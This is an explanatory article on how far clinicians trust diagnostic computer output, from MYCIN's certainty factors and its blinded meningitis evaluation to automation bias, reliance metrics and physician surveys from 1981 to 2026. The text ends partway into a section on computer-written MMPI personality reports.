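# Clinician trust in the output of diagnostic computer systems

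## What a diagnostic computer gives the clinician, and what it means to trust it

A diagnostic system is a computer program that offers a conclusion about a patient. This conclusion, called the output, can be a disease name, a risk score, a mark on an X-ray, a written report or a summary of a consultation. Researchers began writing such programs in the 1960s, and as of 2026 they range from sets of hand-written rules to language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and answer questions in fluent prose. Usually, a clinician has to decide how much weight to give the output before it affects the patient's care. Clinicians may think well of a system but seldom use it, or use it daily without letting it change their decisions, so opinion, use and influence need separate names and measurements.

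### Kinds of system

The earliest programs applied mathematics directly to the patient's findings. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, list flow charts, Boolean algebra, pattern matching and decision analysis among the methods of the 1960s, and judge that each had little or no practical value outside extremely narrow clinical domains. Statistical programs from the same period stored how common each disease is and how often each finding occurs in it. They then used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate the probability of each disease. Heckerman (2016) explains in *The Certainty-Factor Model* that the simplest version assumes that the patient has exactly one of the listed diseases and that, within each disease, the findings occur independently of one another. These assumptions made the programs practical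 to build but were often false.

Expert systems, which became prominent in the 1970s, draw on knowledge that human specialists supply, usually as rules of the form "if these findings, then this conclusion". The best-known is MYCIN, a Stanford program for choosing antibiotics in meningitis and infections of the blood. Its makers put it through a blinded evaluation, but it was never used on the wards. Related programs, such as INTERNIST, matched the patient's findings against stored profiles of diseases. Each finding had three numbers, for how often it occurs in the disease, how strongly it should raise suspicion of the disease, and its clinical importance. Schwartz and colleagues thought these programs were often impressive but poor at recognising an unusual presentation or a disease that changes over time. When they wrote, few programs, if any, were actively serving as consultants to physicians.

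Computers also took on tasks short of diagnosis. In a computer interview, the patient answers questions at a keyboard or screen, and later questions depend on earlier answers. The computer records the responses and may summarize them for the doctor. Computer-based test interpretation turns the scores on a psychological test, such as a personality questionnaire, into a written report about the person.

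Image classifiers learn from large collections of labelled pictures rather than following hand-written rules. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews trials of systems that help clinicians read mammograms, mark possible growths during colonoscopy, or screen people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease of the retina, without a specialist reading the images at the point of care. Language models, the newest kind of diagnostic system, accept a case described in ordinary words and return a list of possible diagnoses, an argument or a draft note. Nobody has to specify in advance which diseases they cover.

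### A MYCIN rule and its number

MYCIN's rules are short enough to read whole. The program stored them in the programming language LISP and could print them in English. Rule 037, one of the examples that Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives, amounts to this:

> If the organism's identity is uncertain, and it is gram-negative (by a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

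The 0.8 is a certainty factor based on the judgement of the expert who contributed the rule. The scale runs from −1, where the evidence has effectively disproved the hypothesis, to +1, where the hypothesis is known to be correct. Zero means there is either no evidence or equal evidence for and against the hypothesis.

Facts about the patient also carry certainty factors, and the program gives a rule's premise the certainty factor of its weakest condition. In Shortliffe's worked example, the stain has a certainty factor of 1.0 (certain), the rod shape 0.8 and the aerobic growth 0.6, so the premise gets 0.6. The program multiplies this by the rule's own certainty factor of 0.8, which gives the conclusion 0.48. If a second rule supports the same conclusion with a strength of 0.5, the program combines the two values by the formula *x* + *y* − *xy*, which gives 0.74.

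Heckerman shows that a certainty factor describes a change in belief, so a factor of 0.8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance. By his conversion, a positive factor equals (λ − 1)/λ, where λ is the likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A factor of 0.8 corresponds to λ = 5, so the evidence multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by five. If the organism had an even chance of belonging to the family before the laboratory reported, the probability rises to 83 per cent. If it had a 2 per cent chance, the probability rises to about 9 per cent. The rule gives the same factor in both cases. Physicians could understandably misread it as the probability itself, since Shortliffe's own account describes the factor as a degree of belief in the hypothesis.

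The combining formula also fails to account for evidence that comes from a shared source. Heckerman gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands had died after the Chernobyl disaster. Three reports should raise belief a good deal, but much less if all three came from one source, and the formula raises it equally in both cases. Similarly, two laboratory findings from one contaminated specimen would make the certainty of a MYCIN conclusion too high.

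### From the patient to the decision

A diagnostic computer's output comes at the end of a series of steps, and an error can enter at any of them. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, dated June 1978, shows these steps for a 34-year-old man treated at Stanford. His doctors did not use MYCIN to suggest the treatment.

The chain begins with a patient's answer or a measurement. One question was whether the man had recently had a persistent headache, dizziness or lethargy, and the user typed yes. That answer depends on what the patient reported and how somebody understood it. Patients misunderstand questions, forget things and conceal them. Specimens get the wrong label, and instruments drift. In a computer interview, the patient types the answer alone. This prevents a listener from misunderstanding it, but nobody is there to notice if the question puzzled the patient.

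The computer then stores the answer. MYCIN's instructions invited users to attach a number from 1 to 10 to any answer they were unsure of, and the program treated every answer without a number as absolutely certain. It therefore stored a hesitant yes and a confident yes as the same fact unless the user added a number. The stored response is good evidence of what somebody answered, but it doesn't prove that the answer is true. Users can also make simple entry mistakes at this step. The program read a body weight without a unit as kilograms, and from the user's entry of 70 it calculated a dose of 119 mg of the antibiotic gentamicin, at 1.7 mg per kilogram. If a user had entered the same man's weight in pounds, 154, without naming the unit, the calculated dose would have been more than twice as large unless a check caught the error.

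The program then draws its inference. The user answered yes to a question about burns, and a rule turned that answer into suggestive evidence (0.5) that the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* was among the possible causes. An inference can fail because the rule is wrong, because the number attached to it is wrong, or because the patient differs from those the system's makers had in mind. Programs that learn from data can also fail in this last way. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* points out that a usually reliable model may keep confidently predicting a low risk of cancer when given an unfamiliar kind of input. Sánchez cites a sepsis model already in use in hospitals that had an area under the curve of 0.63 on external validation. This means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would rank the patient with sepsis as higher risk about 63% of the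 time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The fourth link is the displayed statement, which can leave out the uncertainty in the calculation behind it. When the user asked how MYCIN had concluded that the infection was bacterial, the program listed seven rules with strengths between 0.19 and 0.98, followed by the words "it has been established that the type of the infection is bacterial". The later summary read "INFECTION-1 is MENINGITIS", with no number. This was partly a result of how MYCIN translated its findings into English. Shortliffe explains that the general template would have produced "THE FEBRILE OF PATIENT-1 IS YES", and that the developers dropped the "yes" to get "PATIENT-1 IS FEBRILE". The new sentence read better but no longer showed that somebody had answered a question. MYCIN also used the word "known" loosely in its internal vocabulary, applying it to a value once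 the best-supported hypothesis passed 0.2. With a language model, the gap between statement and evidence can be wider, because a sentence may have no finding behind it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, calls such statements confabulation and warns that users easily overlook them.

The clinician's decision comes last. The clinician can follow a wrong output, reject a right one, or read too much into a right one. In one study that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted incorrect computer readings of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of cases led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clotting. The output may then enter the patient's record, where the next clinician sees it without the steps that produced it.

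Careful work at one step does not correct an error made at an earlier one. If the computer applies a sound rule to a false answer, it reaches a false conclusion, and the printed sentence looks the same as it would if the answer were true.

### Trust, acceptance and reliance

Trust is the clinician's belief that the output is dependable. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the output change or settle a decision. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on decisions made with AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) insist on separating the two because each can occur without the other. A nurse may distrust a sepsis alarm but still start the protocol every time it sounds, because the hospital requires it. A radiologist may trust a detection program but never change a reading because of it. A questionnaire would rank the radiologist above the nurse, even though a log of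 their decisions would show that the nurse relies on the output more.

Acceptance, the willingness to use a system at all, is a third matter, which investigators measure sometimes by stated attitude and sometimes by actual use. Shortliffe and Clancey, in *Anticipating the Second Decade*, prefer actual use. They propose a sequence of seven tests for a consultation system, one of which is whether clinicians return to it when access is entirely optional. A later test is whether they follow the advice, and another is whether patients benefit. Shortliffe and Clancey knew of no medical system that had rigorously passed all seven. Most evaluations had stopped at the second test, which compares the program's decisions with those of experts.

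That second test concerns the system rather than its users, and raises the question of validity. Face validity is the degree to which a system or report looks right to the people who use it. Rule 037 has high face validity, since a microbiologist who reads its conditions will recognise ordinary bench reasoning. Criterion validity is the degree to which the output agrees with an independent standard, such as a biopsy or the later course of the illness. Reading Rule 037 cannot establish its criterion validity, which has to be tested by collecting the organisms to which the rule applied and finding out what they were.

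Face validity nevertheless influences trust. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter from the MYCIN project, argues that users who understand how a system reached its conclusions on several test cases, and find the process reasonable, will be more likely to trust it on new ones. The chapter also gives a good reason to provide such explanations. Physicians are morally and legally responsible for acting on advice, so they must understand why it is appropriate. But a reasonable-looking process can rest on a wrong number or a false answer, so users may trust the system more than its accuracy warrants.

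### What a flag is worth

Even when a diagnostic system has good criterion validity, clinicians can infer less from its output about an individual patient than one might expect. Investigators usually report criterion validity as sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of patients without the illness whom it does not flag. The retinopathy system in Sánchez's review had a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent in a trial with 900 people. If a system with 90 per cent for both screened 1,000 patients, of whom 2 per cent had the disease, it would be expected to flag 18 patients with the disease and 98 without it, so only about 16 per cent of the flagged patients would be ill.

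| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The system flags 18 of the 20 ill patients. It also flags a tenth of the 980 others, and because that group is so large, this adds 98 false alarms. Only about 16 per cent of the 116 flagged patients are ill. A clinician who hears "90 per cent accurate" and takes a flagged patient to be 90 per cent likely to have the disease overestimates that probability by a factor of nearly six.

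In a specialist clinic where 20 per cent of patients have the disease, the same system flags 180 ill patients and 80 others, so 69 per cent of its flags are correct. In either setting, a flag is nine times as probable in an ill patient as in a well one, which converts to a certainty factor of 0.89. MYCIN used the words "strongly suggestive" for a lower certainty factor, but a flagged patient in the screening population would still probably be healthy.

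The flag is still useful. It raises the chance of disease from 2 per cent to 16, which may be enough to justify a second test but not an operation. A patient who is not flagged has a 99.8 per cent chance of being free of the disease, though that chance was already 98 per cent before the program was run. The right weight to give the output therefore depends on the setting and on what the clinician plans to do in response.

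### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using an automated cue as a shortcut instead of searching vigilantly for information. The bias takes two forms: errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out.

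Prescribing software, which displays an alert when it detects a danger in an order, can lead to both kinds of error. A doctor commits the first by withdrawing a suitable drug because of a false alert, and the second by signing a dangerous order because no alert appeared. In the experiment *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed 28.7 per cent more prescribing errors when the software failed to display a needed alert than when they worked without it. The comparison with unaided work matters because people also miss dangerous orders without software, so a wrong decision alone does not prove bias. In the same experiment, correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent.

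Omission is perhaps harder to guard against, because there is nothing on the screen to question. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites reports that automation bias is strongest when the machine's advice is that a case is normal. It also describes automation complacency, a related state in which people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending. The screening table suggests how this habit might form, since a clinician who never looks again at unflagged patients will be right in 882 of 884 cases.

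### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the computer's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Counting how often clinicians agree with the computer measures neither, because they may have reached the same answer before seeing the advice. Researchers therefore often have people commit to an answer before seeing the advice and give a final answer afterward. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment of this type, measures appropriate reliance only in cases where the first answer and the advice disagree and one of them is correct.

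*Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explainable AI, describes two fractions that can be calculated from such a design. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the right answer when they began wrong and the computer was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their answer when they began right and the computer was wrong.

Suppose that a clinician and a computer disagree in 60 cases. In 40 of them the clinician is wrong and the computer right, and the clinician switches in 28, so relative AI reliance is 28/40, or 70 per cent. In the other 20 the clinician is right and the computer wrong, and the clinician keeps the original diagnosis in 12, so relative self-reliance is 12/20, or 60 per cent. The clinician was right in 20 of the 60 cases before the advice and is right in 40 (28 + 12) after it. Average accuracy has doubled, so in one sense the system is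 a success. But an evaluation that reported only the average would omit the eight patients whose correct diagnosis was replaced by a wrong one, and the twelve who still have a wrong diagnosis that the computer could have corrected.

A second clinician, who adopts every answer the computer gives, would also finish with 40 correct out of 60. This clinician's relative AI reliance is 100 per cent and relative self-reliance is zero. The total is the same for a clinician who exercises some judgement about the advice as for one who exercises none. A clinician who always accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect advice would have got all 60 right.

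The fractions have limits. They count every lost answer equally, whether it meant missing a cancer or a cold. They also leave out cases where the clinician and computer are both wrong in different ways, which must be common when there are many possible diagnoses. Calculating them requires a record of the clinician's first answer, which ordinary practice seldom provides when the mark is already on the image as the radiologist opens it. The experiments are also difficult to apply to medicine because 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis analysed used novices as participants.

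## What clinicians say in surveys and interviews

Clinicians' opinions of computers are easier to measure than their reliance on them, because measuring opinion takes only a questionnaire. Researchers have surveyed doctors about computers since the 1960s, and the early results conflicted. A survey published in 1968 found little interest or faith in computers among physicians, while others from 1967 and 1972 found support. None of them asked what a program that gives clinical advice would need to be able to do before physicians accepted it. Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians that question in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*.

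### What physicians wanted in 1981

Shortliffe had built MYCIN, and he and Teach hoped the answers to their questionnaire would guide the design of later systems. Of the 146 respondents, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 were the 41 per cent who replied from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated community physicians, who received the questionnaire by post. The covering letter also invited these 149 to the course, but none signed up.

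One part of the questionnaire listed eight uses of computers, ranging from medical records to standing in for physicians in areas that had too few. On average the respondents accepted 5.5 of the eight. Surgeons accepted 4.35, and physicians in medical fields such as internal medicine and paediatrics accepted 6.03. Another part set out 15 things that a consultation program should be able to do. Respondents marked each statement on a five-step scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, which Teach and Shortliffe scored from −2 to +2. A positive score means that physicians thought the ability important. These are some of the results:

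| A consultation program should... | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
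| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

Physicians rated explanation highest of the 15 items, on average nearly halfway between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". Their ratings varied more on whether a program should never make a wrong diagnosis (a standard deviation of 1.31, against 0.80 for explanation), so some of them probably wanted a program that never erred.

Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave its advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate. Their data do not fully support this. Physicians rated only two statements about accuracy, and both required a program to be perfect. They were not asked whether a program should be right as often as a specialist, or whether it should have been tested on real patients. Nor did they have to choose between an accurate program that gives no reasons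 and a less accurate one that does. The ratings are good evidence that physicians wanted reasons, but they do not show how much accuracy physicians would have given up to get them. Experiments are needed to find out whether reasons lead to better decisions.

A third part has 17 statements about the effects of such programs on medicine. Its scale is reversed, so a positive score means that physicians thought the effect *unlikely*. The statement that consultation programs would lead to reliance on "cookbook medicine" and diminish judgement scored 0.43, which means that respondents on average mildly doubted it, though their answers varied widely (a standard deviation of 1.34). They were more confident that the programs would not waste their time (1.05) or reduce the need for specialists (0.99). On average, they rated only three effects as likely: more government control of practice (−0.26),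 patients blaming the program for errors (−0.23) and higher costs (−0.14).

Physicians in private practice were less optimistic than academics, with average expectations of 0.22 against 0.55. This worried Teach and Shortliffe because researchers were designing many of the systems for private practitioners. Half of those who heard the programs' builders speak at the course filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. They demanded more of the programs than before, with their average demand rating up from 0.44 to 0.72, but neither their expectations nor the number of uses they accepted had changed significantly.

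### The opinions of people with a working system

Many of the Stanford physicians were judging hypothetical programs. Gardner and Lundsgaarde (1994), in *Evaluation of User Acceptance of a Clinical Expert System*, surveyed staff who had a real one. HELP (Health Evaluation through Logical Processing) had been developed over 20 years at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City. It stored laboratory results, nursing charts and orders. Its decision programs checked the data continuously, warned of dangerous drug combinations, and interpreted blood gas measurements.

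Gardner and Lundsgaarde surveyed all 360 attending physicians in 1989 and all 960 nurses in 1990. Replies came from 246 physicians (68 per cent) and 374 nurses (39 per cent). Both groups thought computerized decision support was useful and rated the alerts highly. The physicians did not think decision support would reduce their power to decide or increase their legal liability, but they worried more than the nurses did that computers would bring closer monitoring of their work.

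The respondents also ranked ten features by their contribution to practice. Of the 211 physicians who named a first choice, 132 chose the review of laboratory results, 20 chose pharmacy alerts, 3 chose blood-gas interpretations, and 2 chose antibiotic and infection alerts. Only about 12 per cent of physicians therefore put first a feature in which the program reached a conclusion of its own. Among nurses the share was 13 per cent, and exactly half put laboratory results first. So a good part of the approval for HELP was for a quick way to look things up, which a physician can value without having a view on whether the program's interpretations are correct. The survey had no question about how often those interpretations were wrong.

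Age, specialty and general computer experience did not predict satisfaction, but long and routine use of HELP did. Gardner and Lundsgaarde inferred that experience with a system is the best way to overcome a negative attitude to it. They may be right, but a survey taken at one time cannot show this, because people who like a system also tend to use it more. The routine users included intensive care staff, who may have been more satisfied because HELP did more for them. In their units, readings from pumps and monitors went straight into the chart.

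### The technology acceptance model

Researchers who study these attitudes often use the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989. It holds that people's intention to use a system depends on whether they believe it will help them do their job (perceived usefulness) and take little effort (perceived ease of use). Intention then predicts actual use. Researchers measure each belief by asking people how far they agree with a set of statements. In 2003 Venkatesh and colleagues combined this model with seven others into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology. *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (Khumalo and Alaqra, 2026) quotes definitions from the theory in which usefulness becomes "performance expectancy" and ease of use becomes "effort expectancy". The theory adds social influence, meaning people's belief that those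 whose opinions matter to them think they should use the system, and facilitating conditions, such as training and technical support.

The model has had some success in medicine. *Reasons For Physicians Not Adopting Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2018 review by Khairat, Marc and colleagues, describes a study of a program that advised family doctors on referrals to gastroenterology. As the model would predict, the doctors' acceptance depended much more on the program's potential merits than on their experience with the computer. Other results fit the model less well. In one of the studies reviewed, 39 family physicians rated the usefulness of a reminder system at 4.00 out of 7, the midpoint of the scale, but their intention to use it averaged 5.91. In another, eight paediatricians rated an asthma program much more useful, at 5.80, but their intention to use it was slightly lower than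 the family physicians', at 5.71. These samples are too small to refute the model, which in any case concerns differences between individuals, but they suggest that doctors may plan to use a program for reasons other than its usefulness.

A more basic limitation is that the model has no term for the system's accuracy. Suppose two hospitals install sepsis programs with identical screens, and doctors in both find their program useful and easy to use. One program is right about nine patients in ten, the other about six in ten. The model predicts the same use in both hospitals. Accuracy can affect use indirectly where errors come to light quickly, as when an alarm sounds for a patient who is plainly well, because doctors who keep catching errors will stop thinking the program useful. But a missed cancer may come to light a year later in another clinic, and the doctor who trusted the program may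 never hear of it.

Khairat and colleagues treat low acceptance as a danger to patients, but none of the 14 studies of acceptance that met their criteria examined how it was related to patient safety. Low acceptance is a danger if the program is good, but doctors who refuse to use a bad program are protecting their patients. Their answers on an acceptance questionnaire would still count as a problem to solve.

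### Use and opinion in 2026

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed physicians about AI in 2023, 2024 and 2026. In January and February, 1,692 physicians answered the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). The AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reports that 81 per cent of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38 per cent in 2023.

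The full report divides the 81 per cent into two groups. Of the physicians who answered the question, 72 per cent named at least one use of AI in their own practice, and 9 per cent were uncertain which uses their practice offered. The known rise is therefore from 38 to 72 per cent, slightly less than double. Even this comparison is rough, because in 2023 the AMA gave physicians no way to say that they were uncertain, and by 2026 it had lengthened the list of uses and begun to count partly completed questionnaires.

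Physicians use AI mostly for tasks other than diagnosis. The most common use, at 39 per cent, is summarizing medical research and standards of care, followed by writing discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30 per cent). Only 17 per cent used AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12 per cent in 2024. The total number of users includes physicians whose software only drafts letters, so it is a poor measure of how many let a computer influence a diagnosis.

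Opinion is favourable but mixed. Seventy-six per cent of respondents thought that AI gave them at least some advantage in caring for patients, up from 65 per cent in 2023, and they expected it to help most with work efficiency and diagnostic ability. Yet 40 per cent were equally concerned and excited. A second survey from 2026, by the online physicians' network Doximity, had similar results, though the figures come second-hand from a blog post, *Three-fourths of Physicians Believe in AI* (2026). Ninety-four per cent of physicians were using AI or interested in it, and 71 per cent had concerns about its accuracy and reliability. The 94 per cent again combines physicians who use AI with others who may not. But if both percentages refer to the same physicians, at least 65 per cent were using AI or interested in it while also having these concerns.

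Khumalo and Alaqra interviewed 18 professionals in cancer care and one developer of medical AI, most of them in Sweden, for about 42 minutes each. Many worked with programs that read mammograms or outline organs on scans before radiotherapy. The interviewees were largely positive about such programs, mentioning shorter delays and fewer missed tumours, but were more guarded about trusting them. One said of a program, "I think that it won't happen that I blindly trust this", and expected it to confirm that an assessment was on the right track. Several thought it was clear who was responsible for a mistake, because the clinician checks the output and makes the decision.

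### Explanation and proof, then and now

The AMA's questions are similar enough to those asked in 1981 for a rough comparison. Some of the figures come from its 2024 survey of 1,183 physicians (AMA, 2025).

| | Teach and Shortliffe | AMA surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Explaining decisions ranked first of 15 demands (1.42) | "White box" or explainable model important to 58%, 18th of 21 factors (2024) |
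| Accuracy | Never making a wrong diagnosis not required (−0.45) | Proof that the tool is as good as traditional care, or better, important to 81% (2024); validation by a trusted entity important to 88% (2026) |
| Standard of practice | Program should not become the standard (−0.80) | Tool's being the standard of care important to 56% (2024) |
| Effect on clinicians | Loss of judgement thought unlikely (0.43) | 88% at least mildly concerned about loss of skills (2026) |

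Much of explanation's apparent fall from first place almost to the bottom of physicians' ratings may come from the wording of the questions. In 1981 physicians rated a program's ability to explain its decisions, whereas in 2024 they rated the importance of understanding the model's inputs and outputs. A doctor can want to know why a program suspects a pulmonary embolism in a particular patient without wanting to know how a neural network works. When the AMA asked the 2024 physicians what information about a tool would be useful, 77 per cent chose clear information and references to help explain how it had reached its decisions.

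In interviews, some cancer professionals likewise told Khumalo and Alaqra that an explanation mattered less in reading images, because they could look at the same image and judge for themselves. One participant said they did not need to know how the AI had calculated its result, only whether the finding really looked suspicious. This is reasonable when the clinician can see what the program has marked, but less so when the program detects a cancer that several clinicians would miss, which other participants described as one of its benefits. A radiologist who checks the marked area and sees nothing suspicious may still dismiss a correct result.

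The demand for validation looks new and may be the most important difference, but Teach and Shortliffe did not offer validation as an option, so we can't tell how their respondents would have rated it. The Stanford physicians wanted to examine the program's reasons themselves. By 2026 nearly nine in ten physicians wanted a trusted body to have validated a tool's safety and efficacy and to keep monitoring it. Someone who cannot follow a program's reasoning has good reason to ask who has tested it. Physicians in 2024 also considered it very important to have a way to report problems (88 per cent) and not to be liable for a model's errors (82 per cent). The row on standards of practice also needs care, because the physicians of 1981 were refusing to let a program define acceptable practice, while those of 2024 were considering whether a tool should already be generally accepted before they adopted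 it.

### Who answers, and what they can know

All of these studies rely on people who chose to take part. In the Stanford survey, 58 per cent of respondents had registered for a course on the subject, and they had more positive expectations than the rest. Teach and Shortliffe admit in a footnote that they cannot generalize with certainty to the country's physicians. They write less convincingly in their recommendations that there is no reason to expect a markedly different result from a national survey. Khumalo and Alaqra approached 135 people to get their 19 participants, and acknowledge that people more interested in AI may have been more likely to agree. The AMA gives no response rate for 2026.

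The HELP survey shows how much non-response can matter. If 80 per cent of the nurses who replied approved of some feature, that would be 299 nurses, but another 586 did not reply. The true figure for all the nurses would be 31 per cent if every non-respondent disapproved and 92 per cent if every one approved. For the physicians, who had a higher response rate, the same calculation gives a range of 55 to 86 per cent. The truth is unlikely to lie at either extreme, but the nurses' figure is less certain.

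The physicians' questionnaires carried their names, which raised the response rate by letting the investigators follow up with those who had not replied. But some physicians may have been politer than they would have been anonymously, especially since Gardner was one of HELP's developers and the president of the medical staff had endorsed the survey. Gardner and Lundsgaarde recognized the problem and recommended that an outside agency send out the nurses' questionnaires in future, so that it could follow up with nurses who did not reply without revealing their names to the hospital.

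Better sampling would not close the gap between what people report and what they do. Nurses at LDS Hospital consistently complained that HELP was slow, although it retrieved a laboratory result in less than four seconds on average. Four seconds can feel long on a busy ward, so the complaints are useful alongside the measured time, but they cannot replace it. The AMA likewise recorded what physicians reported about their use of AI without checking it against what their practices had installed. The 9 per cent who were uncertain which uses their practice offered could hardly have said how much they relied on them.

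Automation bias is especially hard to study by asking people about it. A few participants in Khumalo and Alaqra's interviews had noticed it, but in colleagues. One said that once the AI had marked something, some image readers would "just buy the AI's decision" and set their own judgement aside. Another thought younger professionals were more susceptible. The AMA's figures on loss of skills show a similar pattern, with 70 per cent of physicians somewhat or very concerned about students and residents, 40 per cent about their colleagues and 28 per cent about themselves. People who volunteer for such studies may be more careful than average, or everyone may see these problems more easily in others.

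Interviews cannot establish how often clinicians follow wrong advice, because a clinician who does so usually believes at the time that the advice is right. Omissions are even harder to report, since a radiologist who overlooks a tumour that the program left unmarked does not know that anything was missed. A colleague who reads the same scan later, or an investigator who already knows the diagnosis, may notice the mistake.

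## Validation studies: looking right and being right

To catch a program's mistakes, an investigator needs something to compare its output with. A biopsy is ideal, but many medical decisions have no such test, so developers have often compared programs with expert opinion instead. For example, a doctor treating meningitis often has to choose antibiotics before the laboratory has identified the organism, and two good doctors may choose differently.

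### The blinded evaluation of MYCIN

MYCIN's developers first tested its advice on blood infections. The results were encouraging but hard to interpret because the study was unblinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. The developers then designed a stricter test for meningitis, which Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) published as *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* and later edited into a book chapter, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*.

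A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. The selection had to include at least one tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial case, and no more than three viral cases. The team ran MYCIN on written summaries of these cases, without changing the program. Five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries, with no time limit and any textbook they liked. With MYCIN's advice and the treatment the patients had received, there were ten prescriptions per case.

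The judges were eight specialists from other institutions who had all published on the management of meningitis. They saw the prescriptions in random order and a uniform format, and did not know that one prescriber was a computer. For each case, each judge made a recommendation and then rated each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. This produced 800 ratings, 80 for each prescriber.

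| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treating physicians | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
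| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that MYCIN received a higher rating than any of the nine human prescribers. This is true of the individual ratings, although MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. It tied with the treating physicians on the number of cases in which most judges found the prescription acceptable.

The last column is based on whether the treatment would have worked against the organism eventually identified, which doesn't depend on the judges. But this standard favors heavy prescribing. The treating physicians never missed a treatable organism, but in eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. The two standards also rank the specialists differently. The specialist with the lowest rating covered every treatable organism, while the one with the highest rating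 missed one.

The judges often disagreed. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the judges. The other four wanted penicillin with chloramphenicol and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. In another case, most judges agreed with MYCIN's drugs for tuberculosis, but two did not. A score of 65 per cent therefore does not mean that MYCIN was wrong 35 per cent of the time. The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5 per cent, and three of them were qualified to be judges.

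### What agreement with experts can establish

The evaluation is good evidence that MYCIN could choose antibiotics about as acceptably as specialists could from the same written summaries. Blinding matters because judges who know that a computer wrote a prescription may rate it more harshly, or more generously, than a colleague's. The range of human prescribers is also valuable because, if the judges had rated the student as highly as the specialists, their ratings would have been a poor measure of expertise.

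Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they had been a random sample, success in seven out of ten would be compatible with a true rate between about 35 and 93 per cent. Yu and colleagues explain that a larger study was impractical because each judge had to analyse ten complex cases and rate 100 prescriptions. They deliberately chose difficult cases because routine ones might not have fully tested the program or the physicians. However, the judges would probably have agreed more on routine cases.

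The study also tested only some of the steps between seeing a patient and deciding on treatment. Only the treating physicians had seen the patients. MYCIN, the other eight prescribers and the judges all relied on the same summary of each case, so a summary that omitted a symptom or recorded a false answer would have misled them all, and the scores would not have revealed the error. The study did not test whether a tired doctor at a terminal would enter the right facts, or what that doctor would do with the advice. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that MYCIN's acceptability to physicians and its effect on patients were still unknown.

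Experts can also agree and be wrong, a limitation that would remain even with a thousand cases. Kevin Moreland, in a chapter of Conoley, Gutkin and Wise (1991), *The Computer and the Decision-Making Process*, cites experiments on personality tests in which clinicians agreed on what a score meant even though it was unrelated to the characteristic they thought it revealed. A program built on their beliefs would match their interpretations very well. Moreland therefore considers clinicians' interpretations a poor standard for judging a computer's, since a computer report could differ seriously from a clinician's and still be valid.

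### Personality reports written by computer

The test Moreland mainly discusses is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire of 566 statements that people mark as true or false of themselves. It has ten main clinical scales, including depression and paranoia. The average score on each is 50, and psychologists commonly treat 70 or above as a sign of a possible problem. They then use the pattern of scores to describe the person.

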